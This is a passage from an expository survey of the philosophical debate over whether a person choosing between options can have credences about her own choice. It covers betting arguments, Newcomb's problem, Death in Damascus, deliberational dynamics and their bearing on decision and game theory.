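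This remedy fails if the wines are equally good, because she then has a reason, at any price, to sell a bet on one wine and order the other. Rabinowicz noticed a related problem. If red and white are tied, and she may bet on either but not both, Levi's reasoning makes her willing to pay the full prize for either bet. Her credences in red and in white would then both be 1, which is incoherent. That would prove the strong thesis for ties without the weak thesis, but Levi did not want to prove it that way. He replies that no rational agent would pay the full prize for bets on both, and that a tie determines only her rate for "one or the other", which is 1, and not what she should pay for a bet on one of the tied options. But Rabinowicz did not suppose that she could buy both bets. If she buys only the bet on red, for the full prize, and orders red, she loses nothing, and Levi uses the same reasoning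 when red is better.

### The motorist

Rabinowicz's main objection is that being willing to accept a combination of a bet and an act doesn't imply being willing to accept the bet itself. The four options show that the diner is willing to take the bet and order the red, but her betting rate should be determined by her attitude to the bet itself.

He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist would prefer to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he is also willing to swerve without accelerating. If he is unsure whether he will swerve, he is not willing to accelerate, since he may hit the vehicle in front. Similarly, if the diner pays full price for a bet on the red, she breaks even if she orders the red and loses the full price if she doesn't. If her credence that she will order the red is 0.95, a bet with a $10 prize is worth $9.50 to her on its own, so paying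 $10 for it would be a mistake.

Levi replied in 2007 that taking the bet and ordering the red is itself one of her options. He counts something as an option only if she is certain to carry it out once she chooses it. So if she chooses to do both, she will, and the motorist's kind of doubt does not arise. If she does have such doubts, the combination isn't an option for her, and the case is not the one he was discussing.

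Levi also distinguishes two situations in which someone might offer her a bet on the red. In one, she is choosing the wine, and the offer doubles the number of her options. In the other, she isn't choosing the wine, and her only options are to accept or refuse the bet. In the second situation, Levi allows her to have a credence and use it to price the bet. In his view, considering the bet "on its own" just means being in that situation, where she isn't deliberating about the wine. So he thinks Rabinowicz's objection supports the strong thesis.

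Levi is right that the diner who chooses a combination needn't worry about whether she will carry out half of it. But his assumption about options doesn't remove her doubt about which combination she will choose, and that is the doubt that matters for the strong thesis. If she says that she would pay the full $10 for the bet as part of a package that includes the red, she has told us how she ranks the packages, but not how likely she thinks she is to choose the red.

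Levi comes close to accepting this. He says that if the diner has a betting rate while she is choosing, it does not reveal a degree of belief that she will do the act. In a note, he adds that he always intended his argument to be conditional on credences and betting rates coinciding. So he and Rabinowicz agree that the rate of 1 is a poor measure of the diner's confidence. Rabinowicz concludes that credences and betting rates sometimes differ, whereas Levi concludes that, while she is choosing, she should not have a credence of the kind that fixes betting rates.

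### Hájek's doubts about the steps

Hájek separates Levi's argument about empty principles from the one about bets, and sets out the argument about empty principles in numbered steps. On Hájek's reading, the diner must be certain that she will choose rationally, so only admissible options are serious possibilities for her, and therefore only admissible options are available. He questions nearly every step.

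He doesn't see why a rational person must be certain that she will choose rationally. Her rationality is contingent, and her evidence about it is rarely conclusive. Even if she is certain that she is rational now, she may not be certain that she will still be rational when the waiter returns, or that she will choose at all. Levi could answer that he derives this certainty from her betting rate rather than assuming it. That answer is fair, but it makes his argument depend more heavily on the assumption that betting rates are credences.

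A more damaging doubt is whether being certain that one will choose rationally makes one certain what one will choose. Someone can know that she will order the better wine without yet knowing which one is better. While she is working it out, the worse wine is still a serious possibility. In Levi's table, she already values the red at 8 and the white at 4. A diner still reading the wine list has no such figures, so she can't yet tell which package is worth the full $10. Levi might say that an ideally rational agent sees the answer immediately. But then, as Hájek remarks, she never deliberates, and the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

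Hájek also questions whether principles of choice become empty when every available option is admissible. If the wines are tied, the diner still faces a real choice. She might toss a coin, and if she knows it is fair, she should have a credence of 1/2 in choosing each wine. This example is a weaker objection, since Levi claims only that the principles must exclude something in some choices. But it does show that his argument covers less than the strong thesis, because the argument doesn't apply to choices in which there was nothing to exclude. The argument also doesn't show why the diner couldn't have credences for some of her options and not for others.

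Levi, a pragmatist, holds that a person should change her view only if the change is a good option given the aims of her inquiry. Finally, Hájek wonders how Levi could justify, by this standard, the diner losing her credence when she starts to deliberate and regaining it once she has decided.

### The sleeper

Both betting arguments depend on the assumption that a credence equals a betting rate. Hájek rejects this assumption with an example that does not involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, his confidence would fall sharply, because he would expect to be lying awake at five in the morning, desperate to sleep.

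Suppose his credence in falling asleep is 0.99 without the bet and would be 0.3 with it. He will then pay no more than about 30 per cent of the prize for the bet. The natural conclusion is that the bet interferes with the credence it is supposed to measure, not that his credence tonight, when he has no bet, is really 0.3 or that he has none. Hájek and Rabinowicz say the same about bets on one's own acts.

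Hájek adds that Levi himself elsewhere drops the assumption that credences are simply dispositions to bet. According to a well-known argument, anyone who revises her credences in the wrong way will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Levi rejects this argument, saying that she will see the loss coming and refuse some of the bets. But if she refuses bets that her credences make fair, her credences are not simply her dispositions to bet.

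Interference of this kind is common. Rabinowicz and Eriksson quote Ramsey, who used bets to measure belief but compared the method to measuring electric intensity by introducing a charge, which may alter the distribution one is trying to measure. A bet sometimes affects the event, as it does with the sleeper. The offer can also be evidence about the event, because the person making it may know more than the person receiving it. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, the longer version of their paper, distinguishes a person's belief in A from her belief in the conditional that A would be true if she were to bet on it. Her willingness to bet depends on her belief in the conditional, and on what she would think once she had the opportunity to bet.

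Richard Jeffrey suggested that betting rates measure credence reliably only within a certain range, as thermometers do temperature. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that bets have no such range, because almost any offer could carry information about almost any proposition. Another suggestion, which they attribute to Sebastian Enqvist, is to imagine a double of the agent in another possible world who bets on what happens in this one. The double's bets cannot keep the sleeper awake, but an offer might still carry information for the double. One must also already know what credence the imaginary bets should match in order to design them.

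### Buying or selling without knowing which

Rabinowicz describes a betting arrangement that would reveal the diner's credence without affecting her motives. The friend names a price C and a prize S, and asks her to commit to a bet on the red before she knows whether the friend will make her the buyer or the seller. If she is the buyer, she will be better off ordering the red, and if she is the seller, she will be better off not ordering it. Since she does not know which side she will be on, the commitment gives her no reason to favour either wine. For this to work, she must not learn her side until she has ordered.

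Let r be her credence that she will order the red. Buying the bet is worth r × S − C to her, and selling it is worth C − r × S. Whether she should accept the commitment depends on how one ought to choose without any probabilities. Rabinowicz uses a rule from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. Under this rule, she considers every probability she might reasonably use, works out the lowest expected value each act could have, and chooses the act whose lowest value is highest.

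1. If the probability that she will have to buy is p, the commitment is worth p(r × S − C) + (1 − p)(C − r × S), which equals (2p − 1)(r × S − C).
2. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, this value could be as low as r × S − C or C − r × S, whichever is smaller.
3. These two amounts are equal and opposite, so one of them is below zero unless both are zero.
4. Refusing the commitment is worth zero. So she should accept only if r × S = C, which means that r = C/S.

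With a credence of 2/3 and a prize of $15, she should accept only a price of $10. At $9 she might have to sell, and would then lose $1 on average, while at $12 she might have to buy, and would then lose $2 on average.

Deciding her side by a coin toss would not work. If p is 1/2, then (2p − 1) is zero and the commitment is worth nothing at any price, so her answer would reveal nothing about her credence. Rabinowicz therefore needs her to know so little about which side she will take that she has no probability for being the buyer, which he admits is rare. If she even slightly suspects that the friend will make her buy, she has a motive to order the red. He also mentions that the result depends on the rule for choosing. Under Levi's own rule, which compares the worst outcomes when expected values don't decide the matter, she should refuse. At $10 for $15 she might end up as the buyer, order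 the white and lose $10, while refusing costs her nothing.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson later pointed out a further problem with such two-sided offers. A bookmaker who insists that you accept either side, and tells you afterwards which one you have, may well know something you don't, just as the diner's friend may know her habits very well. It would therefore be sensible to refuse the bet even at the price that matches your credence.

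Someone who agrees with Levi could also treat the commitment as he treats the bet, by combining it with the choice of wine. If the agent accepts the commitment and orders the red, she may have to pay out S − C as the seller. This is as good as refusing and ordering the red only if the price equals the full prize, so her rate for the red is again 1. Rabinowicz's derivation therefore works only if she evaluates the commitment by itself, using her uncertainty about what she will order. That was the point in dispute over the motorist, and the commitment can't settle it. But it does show that a credence about one's own present act can have some connection with betting.

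### If credence and betting rate come apart

Rabinowicz concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rate for her options in the ordinary sense. Spohn's argument, once repaired, is a good argument for this claim. To show that she also has no credence about her options, it needs the further premise that every credence is a betting rate. The example of the sleeper is a strong reason to reject that premise, whatever one thinks about deliberation.

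Without the premise, we need another account of what a credence is. Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest that beliefs are states that track the truth and guide behaviour, of which betting is only one kind. Beliefs also influence inferences and emotions, and someone who is confident before a driving test may drive better as a result. The diner's credence of 2/3 could be such a state. It could rest on what she usually orders and how the two wines strike her tonight, and it could lead her to expect a glass of red, even though no simple bet would reveal it.

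Levi says that his argument does not forbid the diner to have a credence about her order, as long as she doesn't use it to work out the expected values of her options. This is good advice for bets. If the friend offers her a $10 bet that pays $15 if she orders the red, and she is still choosing, she should notice that she can buy the bet, order the red and be $5 better off, rather than conclude from her credence of 2/3 that the bet is exactly fair. To reach the strong thesis, Levi also needs the claim, which he shares with Spohn, that a credence she can't use in this way has no use at all.

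## What probabilities for one's own acts do in decision theory

Spohn's second argument, which does not mention bets, is that a person chooses the act he likes most, "be its probability as it may". To choose between the wines, the diner needs to know what each would lead to and how much she would like the result. If the red is worth 8 to her and the white 6, she orders the red, whether her credence at the start of the evening that she would order it was 0.9 or 0.1.

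Spohn thinks that a model of decision making should contain only the beliefs and desires that show up in choices and preferences, so it should leave out an agent's credences about what they will choose. Suppose that two diners value every wine alike, but one has a credence of 0.9 in ordering red and the other a credence of 0.1. They would make the same choice from any list, so nobody could work out from their choices which diner had which credence.

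It would be a further step to conclude that people don't have option-credences. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's objection to that step. When the diner decides whether to take an umbrella, how much she would like it to rain is irrelevant, because her choice won't affect the weather, but it would be silly to infer that she doesn't care whether it rains. Elliott's objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to Levi, who allows that a deliberating agent could have option-credences and says only that they are useless to her. A reply to Levi has to show that they are useful.

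### Harmless, and sometimes helpful

Rabinowicz gives three replies to the no-use argument. One is that a useless credence can be harmless, in which case the diner has no reason to discard the credence she held at lunch.

Hájek adds that discarding it conflicts with two principles that many theorists accept. One is that credences should change only in response to evidence, and opening a wine list is not evidence about what one will order. The other, Reflection, is that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. At lunch the diner has a credence of 1/2 in ordering red, and she knows that she will be deliberating at seven. If she will have no credence then, there is nothing to average. A defender of the strong thesis could restrict Reflection to times when one expects to have a credence, but would have to explain why one should expect to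 have none while deliberating.

Rabinowicz also suggests that option-credences help people divide their attention. If an option looks unattractive and the diner is very unlikely to choose it, she can save time by hardly considering it. This seems true of most people reading a long menu. But Levi could reply that deciding what to think about is a different decision from deciding what to drink, and that he never objected to using a credence about one choice in making another. The habit also has a drawback, since an option that gets little thought because it is unlikely will remain unlikely even if it is the best one.

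His remaining reply is that some choices are unstable. As a person leans towards one act, her credence that she will do it rises, and this can make another act look better. Spohn answered privately that this reply and the one about attention both treat decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate. He thinks decision theory is entirely inadequate for that purpose, and that no adequate theory exists. His answer is fair on attention but less convincing on unstable choices, because in some of them the agent can't work out which act is better without an option-credence. Which choices these are depends on where a decision theory puts its probabilities.

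### Three ways to calculate

Leonard Savage's theory, published in 1954, divides propositions into acts, states and consequences, and assigns probabilities only to states. The diner's original calculation, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 for the red, follows this pattern, with "the red is good" and "the red is poor" as the states. The method assumes that her order neither affects the quality of the bottle nor is evidence about it. Levi points out that the division applies to one decision at a time. "The diner orders red" is an act in her decision but a state in the waiter's decision about which glasses to bring, so he can give it a probability.

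Richard Jeffrey dropped the division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the standard statement of evidential decision theory, which weighs outcomes by how probable they are given the act. In his system a person has a credence in every proposition, including propositions about her own acts. If S1 and S2 are the possible states, the value of an act A is

U(A) = P(S1 given A) × U(A and S1) + P(S2 given A) × U(A and S2).

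P(S1 given A) is usually defined as P(S1 and A) divided by P(A), and this formula has no meaning if P(A) is missing. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* accordingly state this formula only for propositions with a credence above zero.

The size of P(A), however, makes no difference. Suppose the diner has a credence of 0.25 in ordering red and 0.1 in ordering red and getting a headache. Her credence in a headache given red is then 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. If the first two credences were 0.5 and 0.2, it would still be 0.4. Rabinowicz therefore thinks that evidential decision theorists could keep the conditional credence and drop the other two, as long as the diner could fill in the gaps without breaking the rules of probability. Hájek prefers to treat conditional credences as basic, which has the same effect. Jeffrey himself later accepted such gaps. But his original theory derives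 a person's credences from her preferences among all propositions, so theorists who want gaps have to weaken the conditions on those preferences.

Causal decision theory weighs outcomes by what the act would bring about, ignoring what it merely indicates. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, a set of conference slides, gives the formula

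U(A) = P(K1) × u(A, K1) + P(K2) × u(A, K2) + …

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. P(A) doesn't appear here, even in a definition, so the theory seems to rely less on option-credences than Jeffrey's did. But the weights are unconditional credences in the Ks, and if the agent regards her own act as evidence about which K is true, her credence about that act can enter indirectly through the weights.

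### How a gap spreads

Hájek's example of a traveller choosing between Italy and Iraq shows how this happens and where the formula for the diner's headache comes from. Suppose the traveller thinks his wife will worry with probability 0.9 if he goes to Iraq and 0.1 if he goes to Italy. Let A be his going to Iraq and E his wife's worrying.

1. He will either go to Iraq or not, so P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(E given not-A).
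2. Rearranging gives P(E) − P(E given not-A) = P(A) × [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)].
3. If the bracket is not zero, he can divide by it: P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)].

If his overall credence that she will worry is 0.3, then P(A) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. His credence that he will go to Iraq is therefore 0.25, whether or not he has ever asked himself how likely he is to go. If he is not allowed to have that credence, he can say only that the probability of her worrying is between 0.1 and 0.9. Even narrowing that range to between 0.2 and 0.4 would restrict his credence that he will go to between 0.125 and 0.375.

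The proviso in step 3 exempts some events. If the traveller thinks an event, such as rain at home, is equally likely wherever he goes, the bracket is zero and he can have any credence he likes about it. But many other events are affected. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, and believing that he will choose the same next Tuesday. He can then have no credence about next Tuesday's dinner, although he isn't deliberating about it yet. Nor can he have one about the choice of a twin who he believes will choose as he does. Credences about logically related propositions are affected too. If the traveller has a credence of 0.9 that he will go on holiday at all, his credence in going to Italy can be at most 0.9, and the strong thesis rules out even that upper limit.

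For causal decision theory, the important question is whether the Ks are events of this kind.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, a person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. Suppose the probability that he predicted her choice correctly is 0.99, whichever choice she makes. Under evidential decision theory, she should take only the opaque box, because that is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Under causal decision theory, she should take both, because her choice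 can't change what is in the opaque box. If her credence that it is full is f, taking it alone is worth f × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

Levi thinks that this isn't a proper decision problem. As he describes it, the predictor's reliability is a high probability that she will choose one box given a prediction of one box, and two boxes given a prediction of two. Evidential decision theory uses the reverse, the probability of each prediction given her choice. To calculate the second from the first, she needs an unconditional credence about the prediction. Combined with the predictor's reliability, that credence fixes a credence about her own choice.

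The missing credence can matter a lot. Suppose that 99 per cent of the people the predictor expects to take one box do so, and that 99 per cent of those he expects to take both do so. If her credence that he predicted one box is 1/2, the figures above still hold. But if that credence is only 1 in 100,000, the probability that the box is full, given that she takes only that box, is about 0.001. Taking one box is then worth about $989 and taking both is worth just over $1,000, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both. Levi concludes that anyone who accepts the strong thesis should not use Newcomb's problem to decide between causal decision theory and its rivals.

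This objection seems to apply only to one way of telling the story. The storyteller can instead report that 99 per cent of the people who took only the opaque box found it full, and that 1 per cent of those who took both boxes found the opaque one full. Levi accepts theories that use the probability of a consequence given an act, so he can't object to this information as such. The person can use it to do the evidential calculation without any credence about what she will choose, and the causal calculation gives the same answer for every value of f.

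Jeffrey also doubted whether people in Newcomb's problem choose freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that they do, because someone who is deciding can create evidence about her own act that outweighs any earlier correlation between such acts and the contents of the boxes.

### What Levi and Joyce disagree about

Levi has long objected that causal decision theory requires a deliberating agent to predict her own acts. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, answers that it does not. He thinks people do have beliefs about what they will do, and that these beliefs help cause their actions but play no part in justifying them.

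Newcomb's problem supports Joyce. If the person has a credence of 0.5 that the box is full, the formula for gaps gives her a credence of (0.5 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or 0.5, in taking one box. But she needs neither credence to see that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

She can do this only because two boxes beat one whatever the opaque box contains. Hájek points out that when an agent's acts are correlated with the dependency hypotheses, she needs option-credences to have credences in those hypotheses, and she needs credences in the hypotheses to assign causal expected utilities. If she lacks option-credences and neither act is better under every hypothesis, she has no way to compare the acts. So Levi is right about such cases, but they don't include Newcomb's problem, the most famous case.

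Liu and Price consider the disagreement between Joyce and Levi "essentially terminological", because they use words such as "belief", "intention" and "prediction" differently. That may be true of their disagreement over whether deliberating people predict their acts. But the calculation in Hájek's cases requires a number, whatever we call it.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described such a case in 1978. A man must spend tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. Suppose that Death's predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city people choose, and that the man values survival at 1 and dying at 0.

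Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which equals 0.1 + 0.8p. Going to Damascus saves him if Death is in Aleppo, so its causal expected utility is 0.1 + 0.8p, and that of Aleppo is 0.9 − 0.8p. If p is 0.70, Damascus is worth 0.66 and Aleppo 0.34, so he should prefer Damascus. But suppose he notices this preference and p drops to 0.2. Aleppo is now worth 0.74 and Damascus 0.26. He can't rank the cities without some idea of whether p is above or below 1/2, and each ranking gives him a reason to change it. (An evidential decision theorist would not have this difficulty. Given either choice, the man has a 0.1 probability of surviving, so the two are equally bad.)

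Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), models deliberation as a repeated revision of option-credences.

1. The agent starts with a credence for each option.
2. She uses her present credences to work out each option's expected utility. She also works out the average of these utilities, weighted by her option-credences, which Skyrms calls the value of the status quo.
3. She raises her credence in options that are better than the status quo and lowers it in options that are worse.
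4. She adjusts any other credences that depend on what she will do, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

There are several rules for step 3. Under the one Skyrms calls the Nash rule, an option's excess is the amount by which its expected utility is above the status quo, or zero if it is not above it. The new credence in an option is

(k × old credence + excess) / (k + sum of all the excesses),

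where k is a constant that makes the agent more cautious the larger it is. Let k be 1, and let the man start at 0.70 for Aleppo. The status quo is worth 0.70 × 0.34 + 0.30 × 0.66 = 0.436. Damascus has an excess of 0.66 − 0.436 = 0.224, and Aleppo has none. His new credence in Aleppo is 0.70 / 1.224, or about 0.57. Repeating the process gives the following figures.

| Revisions so far | Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
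|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The credence approaches 0.50, where the two cities are equally good and he has no reason to revise it again.

Joyce uses a different rule, which multiplies each option-credence by the ratio of the option's utility to that of the status quo. This takes the man from 0.70 to 0.55 and then to 0.51, so it reaches the same result a little faster. Under this rule a credence of zero can never rise, however good the option is. Joyce therefore insists that an agent must not drop an option to zero as soon as it falls below the status quo. So the weak thesis has a role even in a model that rejects the strong one, because an agent who becomes certain too early can no longer respond to reasons.

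Frank Arntzenius built on Skyrms's work in 2008. In game theory, a mixed decision is a decision to perform each of several acts with a certain probability, for instance by tossing a coin. Arntzenius holds instead that to make a mixed decision is to end rational deliberation with credences in one's acts that match those probabilities. On his view, the decision of the man in the example is the credence of 1/2 in each city that he has when he finishes deliberating. Arntzenius therefore regards option-credences as the result of deliberation, rather than the by-product Levi takes them to be. His theory can use either evidential or causal expected utilities, and he prefers the causal version.

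Ellery Eells had used a similar process to defend evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem. At first, taking one box would be good news, so the agent leans towards it, and her credence that the box is full rises. But once she is aware of her inclination, she already has the evidence that the act would have given her. Eells argues that she will then end up judging the two options by their effects. If he is right, an evidential decision theorist can take both boxes, but only if she keeps track of how likely she is to take each option.

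### The gunman with a lesion

In 2007 Andy Egan published a case that he took to refute causal decision theory, and Joyce uses option-credences to answer it. In Egan's case, you have a gun pointed at a bad king. Shooting and hitting him is worth 10. If you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured, which is worth −10. Not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people in your position have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they miss. The lesion also gives people the nerve to shoot, and 70 per cent of people with it do shoot, compared with 10 per cent of people without it.

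At the start, your credence in having the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4. Egan says that causal decision theory therefore tells you to shoot, which seems wrong, since 75 per cent of the people who shoot have the lesion. Joyce agrees that you should rate shooting more highly at that moment, but denies that you should act on the rating yet. Your preference for shooting is new evidence that you will shoot, and so that you have the lesion. In his view, you should act only when your credences reflect all the available evidence about what your acts would cause, including evidence about what you are likely to do. This happens when your credence in having the lesion reaches 1/2. Both acts are then worth 0, and you may do either.

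This is hard to reconcile with Joyce's 2002 claim that beliefs about one's acts play no part in justifying them. In 2009 he says that because such information is irrelevant in Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists often talk as if it were always irrelevant. His 2009 position is closer to Levi's account of what the theory requires, although Joyce sees nothing wrong with the requirement.

The method also doesn't settle which of your other beliefs should stay fixed as your credence in shooting changes. If you keep your belief that 75 per cent of those who shoot have the lesion, as the man in Damascus kept his belief that Death is right 90 per cent of the time, you finish with a credence of 0.60 in shooting. If you instead keep your belief that 70 per cent of those with the lesion shoot, and 10 per cent of those without it, you finish at 0.40. Joyce prefers the second approach, which he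 connects with the view that free acts can have causes, but he admits that he has no principled argument for it. So the method relies on option-credences, but there is no agreement about what they should be.

Philosophers also disagree about what to do once the probabilities have settled. Whichever city the man sets out for, he will wish on the road that he had chosen the other. Arntzenius thinks that rational people avoid choices they know they will regret. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, thinks that such a choice can be rational, provided that it maximised expected utility given all the evidence available beforehand. The approach is still in use. Fusco (2023) draws on Skyrms, and on the way an agent's assessment of her options can depend on her decision, to defend causal decision theory against an argument by Adam Elga.

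### Spohn's change of mind

Spohn defended taking both boxes for many years, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that a causal decision theorist should take one. He starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you have formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. By noon you will either have earned the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, it is hard to form the intention.

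Spohn's solution treats the decision as an event separate from the act, with its own effects. If you decide to drink before midnight, and firmly enough not to reconsider, your decision causes both the payment and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then better than deciding not to, because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness. He thinks Newcomb's problem has the same structure. If a person's decision to take one box causes both the prediction and the act, she should decide to take one box, and no effect comes before its cause.

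People in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, which is an obvious difficulty for Spohn's account. He replies that someone may have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. It is much weaker than the corresponding claim about the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision.

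Spohn has changed his mind much less about option-credences. His models still contain no probabilities for the acts a person is considering. They contain a separate set of probabilities for each course of action, which gives the probabilities of other events if she takes that course. She may believe that she will do what she intends, but that belief comes from the intention and has no part in forming it. Spohn describes his present attitude to the principle as "a bit more sophisticated", and his main addition is to include the decision itself as a possible cause. So his reversal on the boxes does not depend on accepting option-credences.

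In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn applies the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Spohn argues that mutual cooperation can be fully rational even if the players play only once.

### Consequences for games

In many arguments, game theorists assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all the players are rational, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on. This assumption conflicts with the weak thesis because it can let a player infer his own move from his own rationality. Rabinowicz thinks theorists can usually manage with a weaker assumption, mutual belief in rationality, which slightly strengthens one proposed by Schick. Each player believes that all the others are rational, believes that everyone believes this about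 the others, and so on. If you and I are playing, I believe that you are rational and that you believe I am rational, but I needn't believe that you are right about me. Mutual knowledge wouldn't work, because if I knew that you knew I was rational, it would follow that I was rational, and I could work that out.

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium is harder to rescue. Suppose two drivers approach a crossing where a traffic light shows green to one of them and red to the other, with equal probability. Each does best to obey the light as long as the other does, so obeying it is an equilibrium. In his 1987 argument, Aumann assumed that all players start with the same probabilities for every combination of their moves. Here both drivers assign 1/2 to the first going and the second waiting, and 1/2 to the reverse. The first driver therefore has an option-credence of 1/2 in her own going, the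 sum of the probabilities of all the combinations in which she goes. When she sees a green light, it rises to 1, which the weak thesis forbids too.

The initial probabilities could be treated as credences that the drivers had before they began to deliberate, which most defenders of the strong thesis allow, but this would still leave the problem of what the drivers think once they see the traffic light. Rabinowicz doubts that the strong thesis would change game theory much. He says he doesn't know whether theorists could relax Aumann's assumption and keep his results, and Levi replies that it is important to find out.

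Other mixed strategies look less troublesome. In a game where one player hides a coin in either hand and the other guesses which, the equilibrium is for the hider to use each hand half the time. Joyce reports that Aumann interprets this 1/2 as the guesser's credence about the hider. On that reading, the hider needs no credence about his own choice. Hájek mentions another equilibrium concept, the "trembling hand", in which players allow for small probabilities of slips, including their own. A defender of the strong thesis could probably accept this too, since a slip is not an option anyone chooses.

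Skyrms uses option-credences to connect game theory with decision theory. Decision theorists tell people to maximise expected utility, while game theorists look for equilibria. In his model, players keep revising their credences in the direction of higher expected utility until they come to rest, and the equilibria of game theory correspond to different kinds of stable resting point. Someone who accepts the strong thesis needs another explanation of the connection.

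### Planning several choices at once

Levi thinks the slogan also matters for plans. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a party. Staying at home is worth 6 to her, going and leaving early is worth 10, and going and staying late is worth 2. If "go and leave early" is an option for her now, she should choose it. But Levi holds that at home she can choose only whether to go. She can predict when she will leave, but she can't make that choice yet. If her credence that she will leave early is q, going is worth 10q + 2(1 − q), so she should go only if q is above 1/2. At q = 0.3, going is worth 4.4, so she should stay at home.

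Levi rejects the common assumption that a series of choices is equivalent to a single choice among complete plans. Peter Hammond used this assumption to argue that a rational person must be able to rank all her options. Levi thinks that people with conflicting values may be rational even if they can't rank some of their options, so he welcomes a reason to reject Hammond's premise. The party example gives some support to Levi's view of plans. But that view doesn't depend much on the strong thesis, since one can say that the person in the example can't make her later choice now and still let her have a credence about her present one.

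Rabinowicz mentions a kind of sequence in which the strong thesis does cause trouble. A forgetful driver will pass two identical exits, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. In the usual version, the first exit is worth 0, the second is his way home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he is sure that he turns off at any exit he reaches, he should drive on, because he must be at the first one. If he is sure that he always drives on, he could be at either. If he thinks the two are equally likely, turning off is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1, so he should turn off. What he should do depends on how likely he is to turn off at the other exit. But he will reason there from the same beliefs and preferences, so his estimate for the other exit is also an estimate for this one. He could choose a policy before setting out, but at each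 exit he would still have to decide whether to follow it.

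## Why the deciding agent's own view may differ from an observer's

The waiter has watched the diner order on many evenings. He puts the probability that she will order the red at 70 per cent, and nobody thinks he is making a mistake in doing so. The diner remembers the same evenings and also knows things he can't see, such as how the two wines strike her tonight. More evidence usually puts a person in a better position to judge a probability, so it would be strange if she alone could not assign one to her choice. When defenders of the strong thesis try to explain why she could not, they usually appeal to the fact that she is the one choosing.

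### Ramsey's remark and Price's two arguments

In a 1929 paper, Frank Ramsey wrote that our present volitions are, for us, irrelevant to any past event, although other people can treat them as signs of the past. He added that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency." Suppose that people who grew up near vineyards order red wine more often than others. When the diner orders red, the waiter can become slightly more confident that she grew up near a vineyard. On Ramsey's view, she can't learn anything about her past from her choice while she is making it.

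Ramsey also held that a person deliberating about an act needs beliefs about its consequences, but no definite degree of belief that she will do it. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* reports that he thought whether she does it is not an "intellectual problem" for her, because she can make it true or false and is not trying to find it out. He allowed that someone can ask about her own later conduct, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by dissociating herself from her future self.

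Huw Price turned these remarks into an argument in 2007. As Price read him, the computer scientist Judea Pearl held that there is evidence about how people will choose but that they should ignore it when choosing. Price argued instead that there is no such evidence from the chooser's own perspective. Hájek supplies the missing premise, that credences should reflect evidence, and it follows that the diner should have no credence about her order.

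Hájek replies that the agent has plenty of evidence about what she will choose. She knows what she ordered before and what people like her tend to order, and she may notice a slight inclination towards the red that nobody else can detect. Even without evidence, she could start with a probability for each option, called a prior probability. Someone in a maze with no reason to favour left or right might reasonably give each a probability of 1/2. Hájek also doubts that Ramsey's remark helps Price. Ramsey wrote that our choice is no evidence about the past, whereas Price needs the claim that the past is no evidence about our choice. In probability theory each claim implies the other, but if Ramsey meant the second, it is surprising that he stated the first.

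Price could answer that the diner's past orders don't count as evidence for her while she is choosing. An argument he gave in 2012 seems to offer a reason. He wrote that a deliberating agent has a special authority about her own actions, which "trumps" any merely predictive claim about them and leaves that claim unjustified. Hájek thinks this is backwards, because if the diner has that authority, the onlookers are the ones who should have no credences about what she will order.

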